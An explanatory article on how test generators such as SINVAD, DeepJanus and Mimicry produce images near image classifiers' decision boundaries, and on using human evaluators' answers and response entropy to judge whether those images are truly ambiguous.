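# Human confusion as a test of whether generated images are semantically ambiguous or only fool the network

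## Decision boundaries, adversarial images and the need for a human check

Image classifiers are neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Engineers look for their weak points with test generators, programs that make new images and keep the ones that change the classifier's answer. Suppose a generator starts with a handwritten 4 that the classifier labels correctly, and alters it slightly until the label becomes 9. The classifier has made an error if people still see a 4 in the altered image. If they now see a 9, the classifier is right, and the generator's record of the image as a 4 is out of date. If people think the figure could be either digit, or see only a smear, there is no agreed answer to mark the classifier against.

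An image is semantically ambiguous when people can reasonably read it as either of two classes. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) used a generator to search for an image close to an existing digit but with a different label, and found it unclear whether the result was a 4 or a 9. The best-known example of such ambiguity is the duck–rabbit drawing of 1899, which Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) use to introduce the idea in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*.

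### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. A digit classifier turns that list into ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and engineers read these as the probabilities of the ten digits. The label is the class with the highest probability. An output of 0.90 for 4 and 0.08 for 9 gives the label 4, and so does an output of 0.50 for 4 and 0.49 for 9.

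The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answer changes from one class to another. On the boundary between 4 and 9, the network gives those two classes equal probability and no other class a higher one. Such a tie does not guarantee that a person would see the picture as half 4, half 9. Training shapes the outputs on the images in the training set, and the resulting function determines where the boundary falls. When Hu and colleagues generated a series of images running from duck to rabbit, people and classifiers switched answers at different points along it.

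Five public collections of labelled images recur in this research:

- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, each centred on a black background.
- FashionMNIST has the same format, with ten classes of clothing and accessories in place of digits.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds about 600,000 colour digits of 32 × 32 pixels, cropped from photographs of house numbers, sometimes with a neighbouring digit in the frame.
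- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet, in the version that most studies use, holds about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one altered so that the network changes its answer even though people see no change of class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to l while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled the original photographs correctly but labelled every altered version "ostrich".

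They added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. But when they made clean-looking adversarial digits for a particular network, that network classified none correctly. In this case, how hard an image was for people was a poor guide to how hard it was for the network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that networks misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, and attributed these errors to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. Hundreds of tiny pixel changes, each in the direction that increases the error, can add up to a large change in the output.

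Recent theory suggests that this is not limited to early networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a single step along the gradient changes the network's answer with probability at least 0.95. The step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and d is the number of values in it. An MNIST image has d = 784, so the step would be about 1/28 of the image's length, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. These networks are untrained, so the result is only limited evidence about working classifiers. But if almost any input is this close to a boundary, closeness to the boundary is weak evidence that a picture is a borderline case.

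Researchers usually limit how much an adversarial image can be changed and assume that people would still give it its original label. That assumption can fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Classifiers hardened against adversarial changes still labelled it 3, which was now wrong. In a larger test, they let each pixel's value change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a success when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new class. Images they made by hand succeeded 88% of the time, and those made by an automated method 37%. One hardened classifier had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under changes of this size, but it agreed with the human labellers on 12% of the handmade images, because the guarantee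 applies only if the correct label stays the same.

The cap in that test was generous. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the much tighter cap that is standard for CIFAR-10 (8 steps out of 255 per pixel) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. From a small human evaluation, they estimated that roughly 10% of attack images no longer fitted their original label. A benchmark that keeps the original labels counts those images as network errors, even though people would not give them those labels either.

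### Why generators search a latent space

A test generator could in principle search all possible pixel arrays without a starting image. MNIST's format, with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with nearly 1,900 digits, and almost all of them look like random noise. The recognisable images form a tiny region, and nobody knows how to write a rule that defines its boundary. Software engineers call this the semantic manifold problem.

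A classifier can't be used to keep images inside the region, because it labels static too. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept the versions that raised the network's confidence in some class. After 200 rounds, an MNIST classifier had a median confidence of 99.99% that the images were digits, although they looked nothing like digits to people. The method worked less well on an ImageNet classifier, where median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 rounds, but it still found static-like images that the network assigned to 45 classes with at least 99% confidence.

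Generative models are the common way round this. They are networks that learn from a dataset how to produce new images resembling it, and three designs matter here:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image-making network against a second network that learns to tell its products from real images.
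- A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and so can start from pure noise and arrive at a picture. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, turned to this design because the older two struggle with detailed images.

Such a model produces images from a compact set of numbers called its latent space. Kang and colleagues used an MNIST model whose latent space has 400 dimensions. They ran the same kind of search over raw pixels and over the latent space, with the same numerical target. Both searches scored about equally well, but the pixel search produced static, while the latent search produced something that looked like a digit.

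Generating images through changes in latent space avoids a good deal of meaningless noise, but it makes the original label less trustworthy. A small change to the pixels of a 4 usually leaves it a 4, whereas a change in latent space can alter the strokes, which may move the image partly or fully into another class.

### The missing right answer, and what counts as valid

Testers of ordinary software compare a program's output with the right answer, which comes from a test oracle. Often nothing can supply that answer, and this is called the oracle problem. A 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, excerpted in the slide deck *SBST in the Age of AI Systems*, describes an ideal oracle that is always right, but says it is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases. The survey also says, as a philosophical point, that human judgement could be treated as correct by definition, which would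 make correctness subjective.

Somebody wrote each MNIST digit and photographed each dog in ImageNet, so there is a fact about what those pictures show. A generated image has no such origin to settle its label, and generators mostly reuse the label of the image they started from. That label can be wrong. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, a large study of five generators, Riccio and Tonella (2022) give the example of a house-number image that was supposed to be a 5 but looked like a 1 to the people who saw it.

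The first thing to check about an image is whether it belongs to any of the classifier's classes. Ordinary programs can reject bad input, as a square-root function does when it raises an error on a negative number. But a classifier of animal pictures returns an animal even when given a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one "to which a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". The input domain is whatever the task covers, so the car is invalid for the animal classifier.

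A test image's validity is separate from its realism. A digitally distorted picture of a dog may look very unrealistic, but it is valid because anyone can still recognize the dog. A perfect photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for testing an animal classifier.

On a strict reading of "confidently", the 4-or-9 image is invalid, because someone who is sure it shows a digit but cannot say which one has recognised it as part of the domain without confidently assigning a label. The longer paper on SINVAD, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, uses a looser standard, calling an image "realistic" if a reasonable person could see it as a natural part of the dataset. The 4-or-9 image easily meets that standard. Tramèr and colleagues assume an oracle that gives every image either a single label or a "garbage class", so it cannot label an image as both a 4 and a 9. One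 study's count of valid images may therefore include the same images that another study would exclude.

### From the authors' own eyes to questionnaires

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) ask whether an image on the decision boundary looks ambiguous to a human observer. Their networks compare an image with 2,000 learned patterns, pass each match score x through a function Fₙ(x), equal to xⁿ when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and then combine the results. Many weak matches contribute to the answer when n is small, but the few strongest dominate when n is large, and the learned patterns come to resemble whole digits. They trained versions with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST, and all four had test errors between 1.4% and 1.8%.

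To reach the boundary they used an objective function for each class α,

C^α = Σ_γ (Y_γ − t_γ)^(2m),

where Y_γ is the network's output for class γ, the target t_γ is +1 for α and −1 for every other class, and m sets the shape of the penalty. The function is small when the network's outputs say "α" clearly. Starting from a clean digit, they took the network's second choice and changed the pixels in small steps that lowered the second choice's objective. The first choice's objective rose meanwhile. Where the two curves crossed, the image was on the decision boundary.

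For n = 2 and n = 3, the image at the decision boundary looked like the original digit with some speckle. For n = 30, it looked like two digits morphed together, or like the original with a faint "ghost" of the other digit over it. All these images were on a decision boundary by construction, and the networks that produced them were nearly equally accurate, so a person had to look at the images to tell which were ambiguous. Krotov and Hopfield did this themselves and describe the images as ambiguous to human subjects, but they report no experiment with human subjects, and readers can judge only from a handful of printed examples.

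In 2020, Kang and colleagues also relied on their own perception to judge whether their images were realistic, having called human perception the only true guide. When they randomly switched off neurons in the classifier, its probabilities varied far more on their generated MNIST images than on ordinary test images (0.75 against 0.14 on their scale). This is decent evidence that the generated images sit near the network's decision boundary, but it doesn't show whether people find them ambiguous.

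Work on adversarial images had already used questionnaires. For *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), 40 people viewed 100 MNIST images, half of them unaltered, to check whether the altered digits had really changed class. Kang and colleagues later used the method with more than 500 evaluators, and Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 through a crowdsourcing site.

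The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes manual inspection of generated images as common practice, and these human checks can be very small. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors saw each image with its source class, answered yes or no to whether it was a valid example of that class, and discussed disagreements until they agreed. A "yes" means that a 4, for example, still passes as a 4, but the assessors were not asked whether it could also pass as a 9.

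## How images on each side of a boundary are made

A test generator needs a way to change an image and a score for deciding which changes to keep. These two choices largely determine which images human evaluators see.

### Changing the pixels

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a generator that compares several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image that all of them put in the same class c and picks one network at random. It then changes the pixels to lower that network's confidence in c while keeping the other networks' confidence high. Write F_k(x)[c] for the probability that network k gives to class c, and j for the chosen network. The program tries to increase

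Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x).

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and f_n(x) in the last term is the output of a neuron that no test image has activated so far. The designers included this term because they wanted their tests to activate as many neurons as possible, and it has nothing to do with how the picture looks.

In each round, the program computes the gradient, the direction of pixel change that raises the sum fastest, and takes a step in that direction. It stops when the chosen network disagrees with the rest. The user can restrict the steps. The lighting restriction changes every pixel by the same amount, so the image only gets brighter or darker. Other restrictions allow only a single rectangle over part of the image, or many small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. With lighting changes alone, 2,000 starting images from MNIST yielded between 827 and 1,968 disagreements,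 depending on the network, and almost every ImageNet photograph yielded one.

The finished image lies between the boundaries of different networks, where one network's label has changed and the others' have not. If the picture has a single right answer, at least one of the networks must be wrong. When two networks disagree about a digit that people also read in two ways, both labels may be defensible. Such ambiguity is unlikely when the program has only dimmed a clear photograph.

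Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, did away with the need for several networks. Their program increases

Σ c_i − c + λ·Σ n_i,

where c is the network's probability for the original class, the c_i are its probabilities for the next most likely classes (four by default), and the n_i are the outputs of selected neurons. Raising this sum pushes the image over the boundary towards its closest rivals. A limit on the total pixel change keeps the image near its starting point, and the changes came out about 90% smaller on average than DeepXplore's.

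Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 altered images and found none that had changed identity. One printed example is a 9 that the network labels 4, though it still looks like the same 9. This is unsurprising with such small changes, but it means that a program can cross the boundary between 9 and 4 without producing anything that resembles a 4. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel methods better suited to security testing than to checking how a classifier handles new inputs, because such corruption rarely occurs in ordinary use. The methods also can't move far from their starting images, so they leave most possible digits untested.

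### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

SINVAD, the generator of Kang and colleagues, changes a digit's latent vector instead. Write E for the encoder of its variational autoencoder and D for the decoder. The difference from working in pixels is easiest to see when blending two pictures i₀ and i₁. A pixel blend with weight t is

(1 − t)·i₀ + t·i₁,

which looks like a double exposure, with both digits showing through each other. The latent blend is

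D((1 − t)·E(i₀) + t·E(i₁)),

which the decoder draws as a single figure somewhere between the two.

To find boundary images, SINVAD scores each candidate image i against the starting image i₀ with the fitness function

f(i) = ∞ if the classifier gives i the same label as i₀,
f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise.

Lower scores are better. An image that keeps its old label is useless under this score, and the best image with a new label is the one closest to the start, i₀, in latent space. That image has to lie just over the boundary, since otherwise the program could move back a little towards i₀ and get a lower score.

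The search itself is a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly combines and varies candidates and keeps the better ones:

1. It encodes a test image and adds random noise to the vector many times over, which gives a starting population.
2. It decodes each vector, runs the classifier on the resulting picture and computes the fitness.
3. It makes new vectors by joining part of one good vector to part of another and adding a little more noise.
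4. It resets some of the vector's entries to their original values, so that only the entries that matter for the new label stay changed.
5. It keeps the vectors with the lowest fitness and goes back to step 2.

The score doesn't specify a target class, so Kang and colleagues define the target as whichever of the classifier's top two classes for the finished image is not the source class. They also measured how close the images came to a tie, using the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities. On MNIST, the gap averaged 0.06 for SINVAD's images and nearly 1.00 for ordinary test images. The corresponding gaps were 0.13 and 0.92 on FashionMNIST, and 0.04 and 0.20 on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, where the classifier was often unsure even about unaltered photographs.

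The fitness function doesn't measure ambiguity. The argument for expecting ambiguous images is that, if every point of the latent space decodes to a plausible digit, the search can't cross the boundary with invisible noise and has to alter the strokes until the digit starts to look like another one. This assumes, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, that the classifier does well on realistic images. If it mislabels a clear 4 close to the starting point, the search will settle on that 4, which is a real error but not an ambiguous image. People did rate SINVAD's images as more confusing, on average, than images from two pixel-based attacks.

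A variant of the score assigns infinity to every image whose label isn't a chosen target class. Searching with this variant often fails, but succeeds more often for pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. Kang and colleagues give the intuition that it is hard to draw a 3 that looks like a 4, but much easier to draw a 4 that looks like a 9.

### Moving points in a drawing

A generator can also edit a digit as a set of curves. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced one such generator, DeepJanus. It uses a tracing program to convert the MNIST bitmap into a vector drawing made of Bézier curves, each with a start point, an end point and two control points that set its bend. DeepJanus shifts one of these points slightly and renders the drawing as a 28 × 28 image again. Because the curves stay smooth, the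 result looks like something a pen could have made.

DeepJanus works on pairs. It begins with two copies of a correctly classified digit, changes one of them, and goes on changing one member or the other. For each member m it computes

eval(m) = P(expected class) − highest P(any other class),

which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. If the classifier gives a 5 a probability of 0.70 for 5 and 0.25 for 6, eval is 0.45. One of the two scores, which the program tries to make as small as possible, is

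f₂ = eval(m₁)·eval(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise.

Two correctly labelled 5s with eval values of 0.45 and 0.10 have a score of 0.045, the product of the two values. When one image changes label, the product becomes negative and the score drops to −1. The pair then has one image on each side of the boundary.

The other score, which the program tries to make as large as possible, is

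f₁ = spars(x, A) − k·dist(m₁, m₂).

Here dist is the pixel distance between the two images in a pair x, and spars is the distance from x to the nearest pair in A, an archive of pairs found earlier. A high f₁ means that the two images resemble each other and that the pair differs from those in the archive. Without the sparseness term, early runs got stuck on a small part of the boundary. When two pairs are nearly the same, the archive keeps the one whose images are closer together.

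The score f₂ stops improving as soon as the labels differ, so it doesn't move either image towards equal class probabilities. Only the distance term keeps the two images close to each other, and on MNIST its weight k was just 0.1. A DeepJanus pair therefore usually brackets the boundary less tightly than a pair from a method that aims for equal probabilities.

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two versions of the same digit classifier, one with 99.1% test accuracy and one they deliberately trained badly, with 84.3%. Both runs used the same generator and starting digits. In their examples, the mislabelled images from the weak classifier were still obvious 5s, while those from the strong one were much harder to read. One had a closed loop at the top and could pass for a 9, and another didn't look like any digit. Whether a boundary image is ambiguous to people therefore depends on the classifier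 as well as on the tool.

Given the same starting digit, DLFuzz produced a blurred or noisy copy, while DeepJanus produced redrawn handwriting. However, DeepJanus requires a drawing it can manipulate. Tracing works well for digits but gives no usable drawing for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

### Mixing two latent vectors

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, a generator that targets the boundary with a particular class. It uses StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network that converts random numbers and a class name into an intermediate latent vector w, then generates the image from w. This vector has several layers. In the StyleGAN2 version, the first three mostly control overall shape, the next four texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. Replacing only the last layers of a blue car's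 vector with those of a white truck would mostly recolour the car, while replacing the first ones would change its shape.

Mimicry starts by generating an image of the source class from a vector w₀. If the classifier doesn't assign it to that class, the program draws another. It then looks at the classifier's second most likely class, which becomes the target. If the classifier gives a generated 5 its second-highest probability for 6, Mimicry generates a 6, with vector w_g, and mixes the two:

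w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g.

κ has a separate weight for each layer. A weight of 1 takes that layer from the source, and 0 takes it from the target. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random weights and improves them, using up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image. Mimicry can switch to a different target class during the search if the boundary with that class turns out to be closer.

The main objective is the confidence balance. With one target class it reduces to

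|ŷ₁ − ŷ₂| / (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂),

where ŷ₁ is the classifier's probability for the source class and ŷ₂ its probability for the target. The search makes this as small as possible, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. For probabilities of 0.90 and 0.08 it is 0.84, and for 0.50 and 0.48 it is 0.02. An additional objective favours combinations of weights that differ from earlier ones. It compares only the weights, so two different settings could still produce similar pictures.

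To judge the finished images, Weißl and colleagues use the boundary distance. They take the full list of class probabilities ŷ′ and compute its Euclidean distance to an ideal list b, which has ½ for the source, ½ for the target and 0 for everything else:

d(ŷ′, b) = √(Σ_c (ŷ′_c − b_c)²).

The boundary distance also reflects probability given to a third class, which the confidence balance does not. If the classifier gives 0.40 to the 4, 0.40 to the 9 and 0.20 to the 7, the confidence balance is zero, but the boundary distance is 0.24.

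On this measure Mimicry came closer to the boundary than DeepJanus on every dataset where both ran. Weißl and colleagues suspect that DeepJanus's method of moving points in a drawing is too coarse for fine adjustment. SINVAD was competitive on digits and clothing but fell behind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Weißl and colleagues also counted how often the source class was no longer among the classifier's top two. With Mimicry this never happened on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and it happened in 7% of cases on ImageNet. With SINVAD it happened in 1% of cases on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. Such images aren't on the boundary between source and target, so asking people to choose between those two classes tests the wrong boundary.

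Mimicry also generates its source images. No person wrote or labelled the starting 5. Its label comes from the class name given to StyleGAN and the matching prediction of the classifier under test. DeepJanus and SINVAD start from dataset images that humans have labelled, so at least the class of the starting image is known.

### A 4 on its way to a 9

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* builds on Mimicry but replaces the evolutionary search with something simpler. It begins with truncation, which moves a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

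w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

Truncation changes nothing at ψ = 1. At ψ = 0.6, every entry keeps 60% of its distance from the average, so an oddly slanted 4 becomes a more ordinary one. Lower values generally give more typical images and less variety. On MNIST, a measure of how different the accepted images looked from each other fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.143 at ψ = 0.5.

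The program then mixes the truncated source vector with a vector from a rival class and uses a binary search to find the smallest mixing weight that changes the label. Suppose w₄ produces a clear 4 and w₉ a clear 9. The mixture is

(1 − λ)w₄ + λw₉,

so λ plays the part of 1 − κ in Mimicry's formula, with the same weight for every layer being mixed. At λ = 0 the picture is the 4, open at the top. As λ grows, the gap narrows, and at λ = 1 it has closed into the loop of the 9.

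The classifier's label is 4 at one end and 9 at the other. The program tries the middle, λ = 0.5, and gets a 9, so the label must change somewhere below 0.5. It tries 0.25 and gets a 4, so the change is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further test halves the interval, and after seven tests the program knows that the label changes between 0.492 and 0.5. An image at 0.49 and another at 0.51 then make a boundary pair. With invented probabilities, and the small remainder going to one other class, the path might look like this:

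| Weight λ | P(4) | P(9) | Label | Confidence balance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 9 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The images at 0.49 and 0.51 are separated by 2% of the path. If the pixels changed evenly, one that goes from black to white between the 4 and the 9 would differ by about five grey levels out of 255 between these two images. They look practically the same to a person, so if 60 people out of 100 call the image at 0.49 a 4, roughly 60 will also call the one at 0.51 a 4.

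The network's label changes between the images on each side of the boundary, although its probabilities move by only 0.03, because the label is simply the class with the highest probability. People cannot be expected to change their answers as sharply, and their failure to do so is not evidence that the network detects something they miss. Evaluators can say whether images from this part of the path look like a 4, a 9, either or neither. To find where people switch from 4 to 9, a study has to show them images from a much longer stretch of the path, as Hu and colleagues did with images they steered between two classes using a diffusion model.

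The binary search is guaranteed to find the smallest weight that changes the label only if the label changes once along the path. If the label goes from 4 to 9, back to 4 and then to 9 again, the search may find a later change instead of the first. It also accepts any label other than the source's, so a mixture of 4 and 9 that the classifier labels 7 would count. The search records an image only if it is still very similar to the truncated source, by pixel distance and by SSIM, a standard measure of similarity in local structure. This requirement removes wild results, but it probably also removes some of the mixtures that look most like both classes, since those differ most from the 4.

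A separate method in the same work does not use mixing. It lowers ψ from 1 in fixed steps and stops at the first value where the label changes. This requires no rival class and little computation, but it only pulls the image towards the generator's average, so the tester cannot choose which boundary the image crosses.

### Why a mixture can look like nothing

Latent search makes recognisable images more likely because the generator learned from recognisable images and has few ways to produce static. It can't guarantee them, partly because the usual latent spaces are connected, meaning there is a path between any two points, and the generator is continuous, meaning small steps along the path make small changes to the image. If no real handwriting lies between a 0 and a 1, some stretch of any path from one to the other must show something that is neither. *medXGAN* (2022) gives 0 and 1 as its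 example of a pair whose midpoint makes no natural sense.

*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that when real images form separate groups, a continuous generator that covers all the groups must also produce some images outside them. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) puts an upper bound on the share of such a generator's images that can be realistic, and shows that the region of bad images grows with the number of groups.

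This may not matter much in everyday use, because training can shrink the bad region until random samples rarely fall into it. But classifiers' ties tend to lie between the groups, so a boundary search, which looks for ties, leads directly to the places where the generator is least reliable.

How bad those places are depends on the pair of classes. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) argues that the 1s and 7s in MNIST touch, because some of them look alike, and that the remaining digits are separate, as are badgers and zebras in ImageNet. The claim about the remaining digits seems too strict, since a 4 can easily look like a 9. But the distinction is useful, because the middle of a path between touching classes can be a picture that people read either way, while the middle of a path between a badger and a zebra may not look like any known animal.

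*Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) shows that even a well-trained generator sometimes produces unrealistic images, and that a short path through its latent space can pass through blurry images. An autoencoder may also damage an image before any search begins. When Kang and colleagues encoded an unusual 7 and decoded it without changing anything, autoencoders with very small latent spaces turned it into a 3, a 9 or a 4. A classifier's accuracy on photographs from ten ImageNet classes fell from 67.4% on the originals to 59.5% after an advanced autoencoder reconstructed them, and to 32.6% after a simple one did.

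On ImageNet, SINVAD and Mimicry fail in different ways. Weißl and colleagues found that SINVAD mostly blurs the original photograph, whereas Mimicry builds new objects out of features from both classes, some of them unlike anything in either. Their evaluators recognised a class in Mimicry's ImageNet images less often than in its digits. They identified the original animal in about a quarter of SINVAD's blurred images, slightly more often than in Mimicry's. Blurring a photograph of a hen degrades the image but doesn't make the hen look more like an ostrich.

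## What evaluators' answers can show

Suppose a generator has produced a boundary pair on the way from a 4 to a 9. The classifier labels one image 4 and its near-twin 9. Evaluators who don't know these labels say which digit each image shows, if any. Several patterns of answers are possible, and they support different conclusions:

| Answers to the image labelled 4 | Answers to the image labelled 9 | What the pattern supports |
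|---|---|---|
| Split between 4 and 9 | Split between 4 and 9 | Shared ambiguity: the network's tie falls where people are also divided. Neither label is clearly wrong. |
| 4 | 4 | Only the network changed. The label 9 is an error. |
| 9 | 9 | The image changed class before the network did. The label 4 is an error. |
| 4 | 9 | People and the network switch in roughly the same place. Both labels are right, and neither image is ambiguous. |
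| A third class, such as 7 | The same third class | The search left the boundary between 4 and 9. Both labels are wrong. |
| No class | No class | The images are invalid, so neither label can be right. |

People can label one image 4 and the other 9 only if the two look clearly different. This is possible for a loosely matched DeepJanus pair, but not for images 2% apart on a path. When people see a 4 in both images, the network has changed its label because of something that doesn't matter to them. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive sensitivity. They use excessive invariance for the opposite fault, where people see a different digit but the network keeps its old label.

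Any of these patterns can occur when the network's output is nearly tied. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) reviewed the 300 MNIST test images on which a standard classifier's output was most evenly spread and judged 18 of them potentially ambiguous. The other 282 included invalid images and ordinary digits that the classifier was unsure about. The classifier's uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to which images they found ambiguous. The ratio rests on their own judgement of handwritten digits, so it may not hold for generated images.

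People can also fail to see any class in an image that is nowhere near a boundary between two classes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures while keeping the network's label correct. Under the largest changes, the network was still right every time, with confidence close to 1. Five participants recognised 8–9% of these pictures, down from 85% of the unaltered ones, and answered "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the drop is too large to put down to chance.

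It is hard to train a network to reject such images. Nguyen and colleagues retrained MNIST networks with their unrecognisable images labelled as fakes, but a new search always found more that fooled the retrained network.

### Where people switch from 4 to 9

The patterns in the table shade into one another, because people's answers change over a stretch of the path and not at a single point. A logistic curve is a simple model of this:

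P(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − μ)/s)).

Here λ is the mixing weight, which runs from 0 at the clear 4 to 1 at the clear 9. The parameter μ is the weight at which half the answers are "9", and s sets how gradual the change is.

Psychologists have long collected answers along series like this, using synthetic speech that runs from "ba" to "da" or faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton. *Categorical Perception* (2020) reports that people's answers usually change abruptly in a narrow region around the category boundary, even though the stimuli change evenly. A logistic curve with a small s has this shape. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) plots an MNIST network's class probabilities along a series from 4 to 9, so a network's curve can be compared with a human one.

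Suppose the network's label flips at λ = 0.50, and s = 0.05 for people. The share of "9" answers near the flip then depends on μ:

| μ | "9" at λ = 0.49 | "9" at λ = 0.50 | "9" at λ = 0.51 | Where 10–90% answer "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | λ from 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 0.52 | 35% | 40% | 45% | λ from 0.41 to 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | λ from 0.69 to 0.91 |

When μ = 0.52, the network's label changes from 4 to 9 where people are divided. When μ = 0.80, almost everyone still sees a 4 at that point. In that case, at least nine people in ten see a 4 between λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.69, so the network is plainly wrong on those images, which make up 19% of the path.

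Weiss and colleagues draw the same situation as a map in which a zone of ambiguous images separates two classes. Wherever the classifier's boundary runs outside that zone, the images between the boundary and the zone are clear cases that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that adding those images to the training data should improve the classifier, whereas adding images from inside the zone may not.

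Answers collected only at the flip are a poor measure of how far apart the two switching points are. A μ of 0.80 and a μ of 0.95 both give almost no "9" answers there. The answers also depend on how sharply people switch. With a sharper switch (s = 0.01), μ = 0.52 gives only 12% "9" answers at the flip instead of 40%, although the network is off by the same small amount.

### Measuring how divided the answers are

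Response entropy summarises the answers to one image in a single number. If p_c is the share of answers for class c, it is

H = −Σ_c p_c · log₂ p_c,

measured in bits. A class that nobody chooses adds nothing. The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 when answers split evenly between two classes, and 3.32 when they spread evenly over ten.

Suppose 55% of evaluators answer 4, 40% answer 9 and 5% answer 7. The terms in the entropy sum are 0.47, 0.53 and 0.22, so the entropy is 1.22 bits. If 95% answer 4 and 5% answer 9, the terms are 0.07 and 0.22, so the entropy is 0.29 bits.

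Entropy doesn't show which classes the answers are divided between. The 55/40/5 image has higher entropy than an even split between 4 and 9, but only because 5% of the answers were 7. If half the evaluators answered 4 and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining nine digits, the entropy would be about 2.6 bits. That image would be hard to read, but it wouldn't be a cross between a 4 and a 9.

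Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, use a rule that depends on which digits people chose. They steered a diffusion model towards images that one network assigned to two digits with equal probability, or that two networks confidently classified as different digits, and asked people which number each image showed. An image is a "success" if the two intended digits together receive at least 80% of the answers and each receives at least 10%. It is a "bias" if they reach 80% together but one falls below 10%, and a "failure" if they don't reach 80%. With 4 and 9 as the intended digits, the 55/40/5 image is a success and the 95/5/0 image is a bias. The 10% threshold is low in practice, because each image received about six answers on average, and one answer in six exceeds it.

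The result also depends on which answers the questionnaire allows. Wei and colleagues had participants choose a digit from 0 to 9. People who see only a smear then have to guess, and if their guesses spread evenly, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If the same people could answer "cannot tell", as in the pilot by Borji, they might all do so. If that answer is counted as another class, the entropy is then 0, the same as for an image that everyone labels a 4. The share of people who see no class therefore has to be reported separately.

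### Why each image needs its own count

Totals across images can't show whether the individual images are ambiguous. If ten people each label the same ten images from a boundary search, and everyone calls the same five images a 4 and the other five a 9, the 100 answers split evenly between "4" and "9", although none of the images confused anyone. Ten images that each split their viewers five to five would produce the same totals.

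Calculating entropy separately for each image distinguishes the two cases. The average is 0 bits for the unanimous images and 1 bit for the divided ones, while the pooled answers give 1 bit in both cases. More generally, if every image receives the same number of answers, the entropy of the pooled answers is never lower than the average entropy per image, so pooling can make a set of images look more ambiguous than it is, but not less.

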